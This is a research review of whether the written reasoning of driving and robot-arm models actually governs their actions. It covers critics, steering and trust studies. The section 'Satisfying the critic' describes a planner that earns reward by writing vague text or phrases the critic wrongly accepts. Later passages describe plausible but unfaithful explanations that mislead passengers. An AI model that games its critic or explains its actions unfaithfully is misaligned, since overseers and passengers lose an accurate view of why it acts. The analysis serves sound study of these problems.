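A model can earn the agreement reward by changing either its motion or its text to match the other. The path errors suggest that at least some of the change was in the motion. The error fell by 9%, even though neither reward in the third row, as NVIDIA lists them, measures distance from the human driver's path. Perhaps the text named the right manoeuvre more often and the path changed with it. Replacing the text and comparing the effect on the path before and after this training would test that explanation. Alpamayo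 1.5 does respond more consistently to edited text than Alpamayo-R1, but comparing the two released models cannot show which part of their training made the difference.

NVIDIA applies reinforcement learning to the trajectory tokens that the language model generates, so any improvement in agreement between the text and the action affects the driving only if it carries over to the action expert.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's driving without improving its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo models before and after this training on 200 scenes, and a person judged whether each text fitted the scene. The later model often predicted a better path even when its text was unchanged or worse. Sideways error fell most reliably when the text had also improved, so there was some connection between the two, but they describe the evidence as inconclusive.

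### A chain in which the scene acts only through the text

Foutter and colleagues wanted a training signal that covers the whole reasoning trace, including the steps before the final decision. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a meta-action, followed by a six-second path of 24 points. At the crossing, it might write that a person is stepping onto the road and that the car must give way, then give the meta-action "yield, lane keeping" and a path along which the car slows down.

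Their strict definition of faithfulness requires each step to depend only on the one before it. With *c*₁ for the description, *c*₂ for the justification and *c*₃ for the meta-action, a faithful policy satisfies

*p*(*a*, *c* | *x*) = *p*(*c*₁ | *x*) *p*(*c*₂ | *c*₁) *p*(*c*₃ | *c*₂) *p*(*a* | *c*₃)

The scene *x* appears only in the first factor, so information from the images can reach the path only through the description, then the justification, then the meta-action. Under this definition, if a researcher changes the meta-action from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the path must turn right, and the images must not return it to the lane by any other route.

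Making the path depend only on the meta-actions rules out the common-cause structure, but it would also prevent the car from driving competently. The published list has seven meta-actions for speed and eleven for steering, so there are at most 7 × 11 = 77 pairs, and every path would have to come from one of 77 fixed distributions. "Follow lead vehicle" does not specify the distance to that vehicle, and "turn left" does not specify the width of the junction. For "yield, lane keeping", the car would have to draw its path from the same distribution on a straight road and on a sharp bend.

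Foutter and colleagues' own planner does not have this restriction. It computes every step, including the path, with the images still available.

A weaker requirement would suit robots better: the text would determine which manoeuvre the robot performs, but the robot could use its images to decide how to perform it. Changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" should still make the car turn right, but the car could work out the curve from the images. A robot arm could likewise use its text to choose the cup over the bowl and its camera to place its fingers. A test would then check whether the choice of manoeuvre follows the text, and allow the exact motion to vary with the scene.

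### Five checks and a critic

Testing even the weaker requirement involves changing the text and running the policy again. Foutter and colleagues considered the interventions in their definition impractical to optimise directly, so they replaced them with five checks on the finished output and trained a critic called Pinocchio to perform them. The accuracy in the table is balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent cases equal weight, measured on 250 held-out examples.

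| Check | Pinocchio's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Does the description fit the image? | 0.81 |
| Does the justification follow from the scene? | 0.78 |
| Does the meta-action fit the justification? | 0.94 |
| Does the path carry out the meta-action? | 0.88 |
| Does the path carry out the justification? | 0.90 |

An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. The last check catches cases where the path fits a vague meta-action but not the justification. Suppose the justification is that the car must stop for a pedestrian, but the meta-action is "yield" and the path has the car slow only slightly. That path might count as yielding even though the car does not stop.

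Foutter and colleagues define the second check as a comparison between the description and the justification, but the prompt for their labelling model compares the justification with the camera image and excludes the description as evidence. If the description leaves out a pedestrian who is really there and the justification mentions them, the output passes under the prompt but fails under the definition. The labels therefore may not test whether the justification used the description.

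Pinocchio is a small vision-language model trained on 40,000 examples. A quarter of them paired recorded driving with text written by Google's Gemini, and another quarter came from the imitation-trained planner. The researchers made the other half inconsistent by swapping parts between examples or by having Gemini rewrite one part. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled all 40,000, using the camera image, a plot of the path and a speed chart.

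Four people labelled 100 of the examples to verify Gemini's judgments. Gemini matched their majority verdict on 87% to 95% of the cases without a tie, depending on the check. It did worst on the second check, which concerns whether the justification is grounded in the image. Its average kappa with individual people on that check was 0.385, compared with 0.526 between people, which suggests that grounding is hard even for people to judge.

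During reinforcement learning, Pinocchio estimates the probability *P*ⱼ that an output passes each check, and the reward is the sum of the logarithms:

*r* = Σⱼ ln *P*ⱼ

Because the reward is the sum of the logarithms of five probabilities, one serious failure lowers it more than several doubtful passes. If four probabilities are 0.9 and one is 0.01, the reward is 4 ln 0.9 + ln 0.01 ≈ −5.03. If all five are 0.6, it is 5 ln 0.6 ≈ −2.55. A good description of the scene therefore can't make up for a path that contradicts the planner's text.

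The full reward also subtracts the path error in metres, includes a term for correct formatting, and weights all terms equally. One metre of error therefore counts as much as a change of about 2.7-fold in one check's probability. This equivalence comes from the choice of units, and a different weighting could produce a planner that agrees more with its text or drives more accurately.

### Why passing the checks is not enough

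Foutter and colleagues prove that a policy meeting their strict definition would always pass the checks if the judge made no mistakes. They also point out that a policy can pass without meeting the definition, because it can compute its path directly from the images and still write a description, justification and meta-action that pass the checks.

The proof that passing is necessary also requires the assumption that faithful text influences the action in the way its words suggest. A policy could compute its path entirely from the meta-action and still speed up whenever the meta-action was "stop". The text would fully control the action, but the output would fail the fourth check. ORION's response to repeated "depicts" shows that text can influence a car in ways unrelated to its meaning. The assumption is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, but a causal chain does not guarantee it.

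### Results on German roads

Foutter and colleagues trained their planners on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 from Germany. The table compares an imitation-trained model with three planners that started from it and received different rewards. One reward measured only path error. For another, a general vision-language model scored the planner's output against an expert's reasoning and path. Gemini performed the checks.

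| | Imitation only | Path error | Judge with expert's reasoning | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all five checks | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Description fits image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification follows from scene | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Meta-action fits justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path carries out meta-action | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
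| Path carries out justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| ADE (m) | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

The imitation-trained planner nearly always chose a meta-action that fitted its justification, but its path matched the justification less than half the time. One would expect this gap in a language model that learned to write a path, since the justification and the meta-action are both text, while the path describes motion.

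The path-error reward raised overall consistency by almost 16 points without rewarding the text. Most of the gain came from the last two checks. If the text already named the right manoeuvre, a planner that learned to drive more like a person would match its text more often, even if it ignored the text.

Pinocchio's advantage over the judge was 3.9 points in Germany and 2.4 points on held-out scenes from the United States. It did better than the judge on the two checks that involve the path and worse on the two that involve the scene, where it was also least accurate as a critic. Its path error was higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17 for the path-error reward. The increase is small compared with the improvement over imitation, but these results are open-loop, so errors cannot build up.

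Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also scored the final outputs. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of text, Pinocchio can learn to accept it, reinforcement learning can make the planner write more of it, and Gemini will score the result as an improvement. The human check does not rule this out, because its 100 examples came from the critic's training data, not from the planner after reinforcement learning. The competing judge also benefited from Gemini, which had written the "expert" reasoning, while human drivers had supplied only the paths.

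### Hazards painted into the road

Researchers originally added reasoning to driving models to help with rare situations, so Foutter and colleagues also tested the planners on hazards. They used Gemini to add one hazard to each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a car on the wrong side of the road, and then to compare each planner's outputs with and without the hazard. A text passed if it correctly identified the hazard and stated a sensible response, and a path passed if it clearly responded to the hazard. The strictest score required the text and the path to fit both each other and the hazard.

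The published percentages correspond to these numbers of scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's figures fit a total of 65 scenes, so one output probably went unscored.

| Planner | Text responded | Path responded | Both responded consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Judge with expert's reasoning | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Path error | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The paper reports a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5 on the strictest score, but chance could easily produce a difference this small. The best planner passed in only five of the 66 scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5 passed in three.

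The first two columns contain more information about faithfulness. The Pinocchio-trained planner's path responded properly in 21 scenes, but its text properly identified the hazard in only 12, so at least nine of the proper responses came without a proper explanation. This should rarely happen if the path depends on the scene only through the text. Some of those texts may have mentioned the hazard vaguely, which would have earned only partial credit but might have been enough to slow the car. Still, the nine scenes suggest that the images can change this planner's path independently of its text.

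Replacing the planner's text and measuring the new path would test directly whether the path depends on the text. Foutter and colleagues do not report such a test for any of their trained planners, so their study shows that Pinocchio improved agreement, but not whether it made the path depend more on the text.

### Rewarding text that predicts the action

Instead of asking a critic whether the text fits the path, a developer can reward text that makes the path easier to predict. Foutter and colleagues included such a reward as a comparison:

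*r* = tanh(10 [log *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*) − log *p*(*a* | *x*)])

Here *a* is the planner's own path. The difference in brackets is positive if the planner assigns its path a higher probability with the text than without it. Tanh keeps the reward between −1 and 1. This planner passed all five checks only 25.0% of the time, slightly less often than after imitation alone.

The formula does not require the text to be true or the path to be good. A false description followed by the wrong manoeuvre earns a high reward if one predicts the other. The formula may also have given the planner too little to learn from. A difference of only 0.3 in the brackets produces a reward of tanh(3) ≈ 0.995, and the logarithms add up over 24 points. If most attempts at a scene score close to 1, their advantages are close to zero.

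Another comparison planner was rewarded when its path was more probable after its own text than after five substitute texts that called for a different manoeuvre. Of all the rewards in the study, this one comes closest to rewarding the text's influence on the path. The planner passed the checks 43.9% of the time, about as often as the one trained on path error. But the checks measure whether the text and path agree, so they would not have detected an increase in influence. The study did not include an intervention test, which would have compared the trained planner's paths under its own text and under substitute texts.

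In the Stanford course project *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, Wang, who also co-wrote the Pinocchio study, tried rewarding text that helped predict the human driver's path. One version rewarded the planner according to how much using its text reduced path error. This gave an error of 6.10 metres, compared with 6.08 when accuracy was rewarded directly and 6.33 before reinforcement learning. Two versions based on probability did slightly worse than no reinforcement learning.

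Wang does not consider this a fair test. The planner writes its coordinates digit by digit, and nearly equal distances such as 3.99 and 4.00 can have no digits in common, so a simple probability of the written path is a poor measure of how close it is. To avoid this problem, Wang trained an extra network to estimate probabilities, but only on the planner's internal states without reasoning text. When the states included reasoning, the network's estimates were far off. Training was also so short that the planner barely changed.

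A reward for useful reasoning can't do much if the reasoning hardly affects the model's accuracy to begin with, and that may have been the case here. In 336 scenes where the planner wrote a complete path both with and without reasoning, its mean error was 6.840 metres with reasoning and 6.841 metres without. The reasoning made up only about 5% of the text and image tokens the planner had to process.

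### Selecting text before training on it

In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026), Ganai, Luo and colleagues use prediction to choose the training text. A separate model first writes several kinds of text for each demonstration, such as a plan, a list of visible objects and the next movement. The researchers drop parts at random to create different combinations. They then train one model both to write text and an action from a scene and to write text when it already has the action.

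For each demonstration, the model proposes several texts with the expert's action in view. Each text gets the weight

*w* = *p*(*c*, *a* | *x*) / *q*(*c* | *x*, *a*) = *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*) × *p*(*c* | *x*) / *q*(*c* | *x*, *a*)

where *p* is the model working from the scene alone and *q* is the model that has also received the action. The first factor is high if the text makes the expert's action likely. The remaining ratio is low if the model would write the text only with hindsight. Suppose one text has a weight of 0.15 and another 0.05. The method picks one at random in proportion to the weights, so it keeps the first three times out of four. A new policy then learns from the chosen texts.

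The new policies usually did better with selected text than with all of it. On LIBERO-90, success was 79.5% with selected text, 78.6% with all of it and 75.9% with none, and selection halved the number of tokens. In a driving test, the collision rate was 0.30% with selected text and 0.38% with all of it. On a real robot arm, the policy trained on selected text succeeded in 94 of 117 attempts, the one trained on all the text in 74, and the one trained on none in 62.

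The researchers had switched off the robot's text generation in those attempts for speed, so the gain came from what the policy had learned during training, as with reasoning dropout. The gain is therefore not evidence that the text explains the arm's movements.

Selection also favours text that predicts an action over text that gives a reason for it. The method kept short movement phrases such as "move left" and tended to drop the sentences explaining them, because the phrases already contain most of what the policy needs. A person who wants to know why the arm moved left would lose the more useful sentence. Some irrelevant text also remained after selection. When Ganai and colleagues added subjective remarks about the weather to a navigation task, about 36.7% of the selected traces still contained them, a lower share than for any other kind of text.

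### Criticising a plan before acting on it

In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model to check its own plan. The model first writes a sequence of timed meta-actions, such as "keep speed" for 0.9 seconds and then "accelerate". It can then generate the path directly, or first write a short critique and a corrected set of meta-actions. At a junction, for example, it might change a plan to accelerate into one to slow down and yield.

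To find training scenes, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model twice, once with its own meta-actions and once with meta-actions extracted from the human driver's path. They kept the scenes where the driver's meta-actions gave a more accurate path and the model's own path was off by more than a set threshold. Swapping the meta-actions is a replacement test like those in the previous section. The path improved in many scenes, which suggests that meta-actions influence it.

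The critiques have the same weakness as other reconstructed reasons. The larger model that wrote them was given both the faulty plan and the expert's plan and told to rely on visible evidence. Since its input identified which plan to reject, it could criticize a reasonable plan simply because the human driver had done something else. The driving model then learned to write similar critiques by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

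The supplement to *Counterfactual VLA* compares the model with a version that generates meta-actions but does not critique them. Each model predicted six paths per scene. Overlap measures how closely the meta-actions match the expert's, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| | No critique | With critique |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best path (m) | 0.726 | 0.671 |
| Average error of all six paths (m) | 1.461 | 1.457 |
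| Overlap with expert's meta-actions | 0.9236 | 0.9207 before revision, 0.9231 after |
| Collision rate | 1.96% | 1.77% |

The best path improved by nearly 8%, but the average barely changed. The revised meta-actions were also no closer to the expert's than those of the model without revision. The model generated a critique in only 22% of scenes, so averaging over all scenes understates the effect of a revision. Even so, these figures do not support the simple explanation that the model drives better because it detects and corrects bad plans. Some of the gain may come from the extra training or from more varied paths. A second round of training did lower the average error, to 1.390 metres, and the model generated critiques in only 12% of scenes.

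Training on critiques for every scene, instead of only for selected scenes, did not reliably improve the model's paths. The model wrote a critique 67% of the time, and its best path was slightly worse, although its average path was slightly better.

The design makes it easy to test whether the critique affects the correction. A researcher could keep the first plan and replace the critique with a favorable one. If the model still made the same correction, the correction would have come from the images rather than the critique.

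### Satisfying the critic

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that raises the reward. A planner can earn reward from Pinocchio by making its path follow its text, as the designers intend. It can also compute the path from the images and learn to describe it more accurately, or learn which phrases Pinocchio wrongly accepts. All three earn the same reward, but only the first makes the path depend on the text.

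Vague justifications may pass this check most easily. The labelling prompt tells Gemini to accept a path if the justification makes no specific claim about motion, and not to count soft language as a claim. "The car should proceed with care" would therefore fit almost any path. The share of paths that fitted their justification rose from 43.2% to 71.1%, but Foutter and colleagues do not report whether the justifications became less specific. Alpamayo-R1's agreement reward avoids this problem by giving nothing for text it cannot interpret.

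NVIDIA also penalised its model for moving too far from the imitation-trained version, partly to keep it from exploiting errors in the rewards. Foutter and colleagues used no such penalty. They kept the path-error term, which stops the planner from choosing a bad path just because it is easy to describe, but that term does not restrict the wording.

Some of the improvement is probably real. The Pinocchio-trained planner's path responded to 21 of the painted hazards, compared with 16 for the planner trained with the path-error reward, and a planner that had only learned to exploit its critic would be unlikely to respond to more of them. But the difference is small enough that it could be chance, and better responses to hazards could also come from better use of the images.

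Having people or an unrelated model score the trained planner's text would show whether it had become more accurate or only more acceptable to Gemini. Counting specific claims before and after training would show whether the text had become vaguer. Neither check would measure the text's influence on the path, which still requires replacing the text. A replacement test could become part of the reward, as in the comparison planner with substitute texts. But a planner rewarded only for reacting to changes in its text could learn to react to length or vocabulary, as ORION does, so the reward should also require the path to stay the same when a paraphrase replaces the text.

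## Using the text while the robot is running

A robot's movement can fail to carry out a correct written plan, or the plan can be wrong. Developers can try to fix either problem while the robot is running, without changing the policy's weights. Suppose a user asks for the soup. If the plan names the soup but the arm is about to grasp the cream cheese, a program can keep the plan and choose a different movement. If the plan names the cream cheese, the program has to correct the text, which helps only if the correction changes the arm's movement.

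### Simulating ten movements and choosing one

*Do What You Say* describes a way to choose among a robot's possible movements. Researchers at NVIDIA and three universities trained a policy to list the steps of a task, note which ones are done and state the next one. The policy then acts until it is ready to write again. It generates movements partly at random, so the same written step can lead to different movements, only some of which achieve the step.

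When the policy writes a new step, such as "pick up the soup", the program has it generate ten candidate sequences of movements. Each movement depends on what the camera would show after the previous one, so ten copies of a simulator play out the candidates in parallel. When a candidate ends, the program sends the written step, an image of the scene at the start of the task, and images of the outcome to GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI. GPT-4o judges whether the outcome achieves the step. The robot carries out the first candidate to pass, without waiting for the rest.

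The benefit of extra candidates depends on how often the policy succeeds without them. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

If each candidate independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 99.9% for *p* = 0.5 and 40% for *p* = 0.05. Sampling more candidates doesn't help if the policy never succeeds. GPT-4o also has to identify a successful candidate, and it was sometimes wrong about whether the gripper was touching an object or what had happened to an object hidden from view.

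The table shows success rates on simulated household tasks after training on the largest of three datasets. Each policy attempted every task 50 times.

| Test | No text | Text, one candidate | Text, choice of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Instruction rephrased | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
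| New background and camera position | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 16% | 38% | 53% |

On the familiar tasks, the gain was probably smaller than eight points, because the published results for the individual tasks average 91% with one candidate, not 89%. The gains were larger under the most difficult conditions, where the policy often wrote a good plan and then failed to carry it out. For the new combinations, the benefit depended on the training data. With the smallest dataset, choosing among ten candidates gave 16%, compared with 18% for one. As the formula suggests, selection can't help much when the policy rarely produces a successful movement.

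These results come from unusually favourable conditions. The robot acted in the same simulator that predicted its outcomes, so the predictions were exact. In effect, it had up to ten tries at each step and kept one that GPT-4o accepted. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed virtual copy of its surroundings, and errors in either could let bad candidates pass.

Verification also adds delay. The average computing time per movement step rose from 147 milliseconds with one candidate to 347 with ten. These averages spread the verification time over many movements, but a single GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds. A simulator can pause for that long, but a real arm would have to stand still before each new step of the plan.

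*From Reasoning to Action* (2026) avoids most of this computation by verifying candidates in advance. A separate network learns from the verified candidates which random numbers the policy should start from when it computes a movement. The policy stays frozen and generates only one candidate at run time. However, no verifier checks the outcome of that movement before the robot performs it.

### What selection does with a wrong plan

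*Do What You Say* checks movements against the plan, but not the plan against the user's request. The researchers considered this a minor problem because the plans were usually right. They report that the policy trained on the smallest dataset produced only correct text on familiar tasks.

The experiments did not test wrong plans, but the design suggests that selecting actions to match the text would remove helpful mismatches as well as harmful ones. GPT-4o receives the written step without the user's full instruction. If the step names the cream cheese when the user asked for the soup, GPT-4o should reject a candidate that picks up the soup and accept one that picks up the cream cheese. Without this selection, a policy that followed its text only loosely might have picked up the soup anyway.

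GPT-4o also receives images only of the scene before and after the movement, so a candidate that struck someone's hand on the way could pass if it ended with the right object in the gripper.

Selection gives the text an influence that it may not have had before. Suppose a policy ignores its written step, and half of its candidate movements go to the soup and half to the cream cheese. The verifier chooses among them according to the text, so changing "soup" to "cream cheese" changes what the robot does. The text is then part of the reason for the robot's action, even though the policy ignored it. But if all ten candidates go to the cream cheese, no wording of the plan can make the arm pick up the soup, because the verifier can only choose among the policy's candidates.

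### Correcting a sentence while the model writes it

When the text is wrong, someone or something has to correct it. Zawalski and colleagues relied on a human operator to notice the mistake. Karnik and colleagues' method, TRUST, replaces the operator with a second model. This model receives the text written so far and the same images as the policy, and predicts whether the finished text will be correct.

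To train TRUST, the researchers had the policy write six texts for each scene and kept the scenes where the texts contradicted each other. A vision-language model then labelled a text correct if it described the scene accurately and proposed suitable behaviour. The researchers discarded texts that the model could not judge, which left about 49,000 driving texts and 47,000 robot-arm texts for training. TRUST learned to predict the label from any opening part of a text. If a sentence begins "nudge left due to the stopped vehicle" and the lane is empty, the predicted probability that the text is correct should fall before the sentence is complete.

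When the probability falls below a set threshold, TRUST changes how the policy chooses its next word (strictly, its next token). It takes the ten words with the highest probability and reweights them:

*p*′(*w*) ∝ *p*(*w*) exp(*β* *g*(*w*))

Here *p*(*w*) is the policy's own probability for word *w*, and *β* sets the strength of the correction. The score *g*(*w*) is the log-odds ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), where *P* is the predicted probability of a correct text if *w* comes next. The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the ten results to sum to one. The published formula also subtracts the average of the ten scores, but the rescaling cancels this out.

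Suppose the policy has written "stop for the" and the next word is either "van", with probability 0.8, or "sign", with probability 0.2. TRUST predicts a 50% chance of a correct text after "van" and 55% after "sign", so the scores are 0 and about 0.20. In the driving experiments *β* was 15, which multiplies the weight of "sign" by exp(15 × 0.20) ≈ 20. Rescaling the two weights to sum to 1 gives "sign" a probability of about 84%. A difference of five percentage points in TRUST's predictions is enough to change which word is more likely, so a prediction error of that size could do the same.

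### Fewer collisions on difficult drives

Karnik and colleagues first applied TRUST to Alpamayo 1.5. TRUST's verdict matched that of the judge, Claude Opus 5, on 88.9% of 730 texts from new scenes. Steering raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76.1% of the wrong texts and made 5.6% of the right ones wrong.

For comparison, they had the policy write four complete texts and used TRUST's predictions only to pick the best. This took about the same time, and 85.9% of the chosen texts were correct. It made fewer correct texts wrong, but it could not help when all four were wrong. Both results depend on the judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, judged a sample of 100 scenes instead, the share of correct texts rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, a similar gain from a lower start.

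The researchers then let the model drive on 888 clips in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator. They paid special attention to 300 clips where the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the human driver's path.

| | Unsteered | Best of four texts | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, all 888 clips | 16.22% | 16.33% | 15.32% |
| Collisions, 300 difficult clips | 15.33% | 15.33% | 10.67% |
| Close encounters, 300 difficult clips | 5.00% | 3.67% | 6.00% |
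| Greatest distance from human path, difficult clips | 67.33 m | 61.67 m | 59.56 m |

On the difficult clips, collisions fell by 30.4%, from 46 clips to 32. On the full set, they fell from 144 to 136, which is not statistically significant. Collisions on the other 588 clips therefore rose from 98 to 104. The increase could be due to chance, but TRUST's safety benefit appeared only on the difficult clips.

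The way the researchers chose that group may also exaggerate the improvement. They selected clips where the unsteered car had gone badly off course, perhaps partly through bad luck, so a second unsteered run would probably stay somewhat closer to the human path. This objection applies more to the improvement in distance than to the fall in collisions, because the researchers did not use collisions to select the clips, and collisions did not fall when the policy used the best of four texts. Repeating the unsteered drives with new random numbers would show whether the selection exaggerated the improvement.

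The experiment is still good evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's text influences its driving. The policy was frozen and only its text differed between conditions, so only the text or chance could have caused the differences in driving. The replacement sentences were also natural, composed of words the policy had rated as likely. In one example, the unsteered text cited a green light for traffic going straight, although the car was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. When the text was corrected to call for stopping, the car slowed down, and the error of the best of six predicted paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

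It is less clear that the car drove better because its text was more accurate. Choosing the best of four texts also made the text considerably more accurate, but did not reduce collisions. With TRUST, the model wrote about braking 6,066 times on the difficult clips, compared with 2,701 times without it. The total speed lost after such statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 m/s, mostly because there were more of them. Without TRUST, the car drove 2.57 m/s faster than the human driver on average, and TRUST reduced this to 2.27 m/s. Perhaps any text that mentioned braking more often would have helped. Inserting the same number of braking statements at random moments would show how much the accuracy of each statement mattered.

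TRUST increased computing time by about 81%, to roughly 2.3 seconds per decision. At 10 m/s, a car travels 23 metres in that time. The unsteered model already took well over a second in the same setup, so faster software could help, but the method is not yet ready for a moving car.

### Better claims about the grip, but no more success

Karnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm policy that writes a new text before every ten movements. They scored four kinds of claim separately.

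| Kind of claim | Correct without steering | Change with TRUST (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the gripper holds an object | 69.3% | +20.9 |
| What the arm should do next | 68.8% | +17.2 |
| Where things are | 82.2% | +0.7 |
| Which object is which | 94.4% | −1.3 |

The share of correct claims about the grip therefore rose to 90.2%. In one case, the policy had generated text in which the gripper was holding a moka pot and the next step was to put it on the stove, although the gripper was empty. In the steered text, the gripper was above the pot and the next step was to grasp it. Corrections like this should help, because the arm has to pick up the pot before it can put it on the stove.

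Yet across 1,509 attempts on LIBERO-Plus, the success rate was 78.9% without steering and 78.3% with it. The text clearly affected some movements, but correcting it turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

The gripper's movements suggest why. About 81% of the unsteered texts stated an intention to grasp or release something, but in the ten movements that followed, the fingers moved more than 2 millimetres in the stated direction only 9.0% of the time. They moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and barely moved in the remaining 76.1%. Some of the cases where they barely moved may be harmless, because a text can call for grasping a pot several movements before the arm reaches it. This delay is a less likely explanation for the opposite movements. When the text called for a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

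With TRUST, movements in the stated direction rose to 14.0% and movements in the opposite direction fell to 10.4%. The agreement may have improved just because the text described the situation more accurately, while the gripper moved much as it would have anyway.

The result conflicts with the aim of DeepThinkVLA's training. Yin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on task success makes the text matter to the action, although the reward does not score the text's meaning. In their main test, restricting the arm's joints reduced success by 32.0 points before reinforcement learning and by 24.4 points after it. When they masked the trained policy's text, the fall was 27.7 points. The text therefore accounts for about 3 of the 7.6 points gained, and most of the benefit remained without it. Masking all the text also cannot show which of its claims were useful.

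### Choosing the object and closing the gripper

Trinh and colleagues found that swapping object names in DeepThinkVLA's text changes what the policy achieves. This seems to contradict the TRUST result, but both results make sense if the policy uses its text to choose an object and relies on its cameras to operate the gripper. TRUST improved the text's claims about the grip and the next action, but hardly improved its claims about objects, nearly all of which were already right.

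A plausible reason for this division is that the images contain only some of the information the policy needs. A camera on the arm's wrist shows whether the gripper is holding something, so the policy does not need text for that, but no image in LIBERO-Goal shows which task the user wants.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this explanation. Replacing the policy's own text with random text lowered success on LIBERO-Goal from 96.8% to 60.2%, but lowered it by only 1.2 to 6.4 points on the other three sets of tasks. Masking the text lowered success on LIBERO-Goal by less than one point, presumably because the instruction still named the right object. The text can evidently mislead the policy about its goal even when the policy does not need the text to identify that goal.

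In 100 further attempts, Karnik and colleagues replaced the text before the policy computed its movements. Success was 86% with the policy's own text, 87% with false claims about the grip and 91% with no text. False claims about which object was which also gave 87%, although the proposed explanation predicts that these should have lowered success.

The mix of tasks probably explains part of the discrepancy. The larger LIBERO-Plus experiment drew only about a quarter of its attempts from LIBERO-Goal. If the 100 attempts had a similar mix, the losses that Trinh and colleagues measured on the four sets would average about 8 points. That is outside the uncertainty range for the 100 attempts, from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7, so the mix may not explain the whole discrepancy. The two groups also edited the object names differently, and the repeated markers in Trinh and colleagues' experiment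 may have changed the size of their effect.

The division between object and grip is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that still needs a direct test. A researcher could repeat the same LIBERO-Goal attempts, changing only the object's name in one run, only the claim about the grip in another, and only the stated direction in a third. Measuring which object the arm approaches and when the gripper closes would reveal more than the success rate, which can stay the same while the movements change.

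Researchers should test separately whether each kind of claim influences the robot's actions, because an average over the whole text can hide both a strong effect and a missing one. In Alpamayo 1.5, for example, statements about braking affect its speed, but the side it states for a manoeuvre does not predict its path. An operator who knew this would have some reason to rely on "slow down" and much less to rely on "nudge left".

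Such tests would also show which kind of intervention to use. Correcting a claim is worthwhile if the policy acts on it. If the policy ignores the claim, as DeepThinkVLA seems to do with claims about its grip, a program could still choose a candidate movement that matches the corrected text, if the policy generates one.

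## How passengers and operators respond to explanations

Passengers and most operators cannot replace a policy's text or mask its images to find out what caused an action. They have only the explanation and what they can see for themselves.

A car that brakes only for a red light may cite a pedestrian who really is crossing as the reason. A passenger may like this explanation, trust the car more, and expect it to brake for the next pedestrian. If that pedestrian steps out while the light is green, the car may drive on, and the passenger may realise too late that they should have intervened.

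The example involves four outcomes that studies often merge: liking the explanation, trusting the robot, predicting its next action and knowing when to intervene. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can increase liking and trust. It should make people worse at predicting the robot's actions and knowing when to intervene whenever either the stated cause or the real one is present without the other.

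People seem to want explanations that help them predict what a robot will do and decide when to intervene. In *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024), 41 participants wanted to know how an automated car would behave in particular situations and when they could rely on it. Researchers have more often measured trust. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) reviewed 21 studies of various AI systems, 15 of which measured only how trustworthy people found the model.

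### Announcing the action or the reason

In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

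Drivers who heard the reason for the car's action rated the car higher on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability. They gave it an average of 24.3, compared with 21.4 from drivers who did not hear the reason, a difference of slightly more than half a standard deviation. Drivers felt best when they heard only the reason and worst when they heard both the action and the reason.

Yet drivers who heard both the action and the reason for it drove most safely, running over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking". Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing only the action led drivers to leave responsibility to the car. Running over the road edge was the only one of six safety measures to show a significant effect, so the result could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the message people like best is not always the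 one that most helps them drive safely.

The reasons given in this experiment were always correct, because the simulator triggered both the message and the braking when a hazard appeared. The results therefore show how correct reasons can affect drivers, but the reasons in text generated by a driving model are not guaranteed to be correct.

### When and how the explanation arrives

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated, fully self-driving car. Each person took four drives with unexpected manoeuvres. In one drive, a voice explained each manoeuvre seven seconds in advance, and in another it did so within a second afterwards. A third drive had no explanations, and in the fourth the car asked for permission to act.

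Participants gave the highest trust ratings when the car explained its actions in advance. Differences between the four drives accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust, after allowing for differences between people. The average trust rating across early and late explanations did not differ significantly from the rating without an explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly either. Participants trusted the car less when it asked for permission than when it explained in advance, and they also considered it less intelligent.

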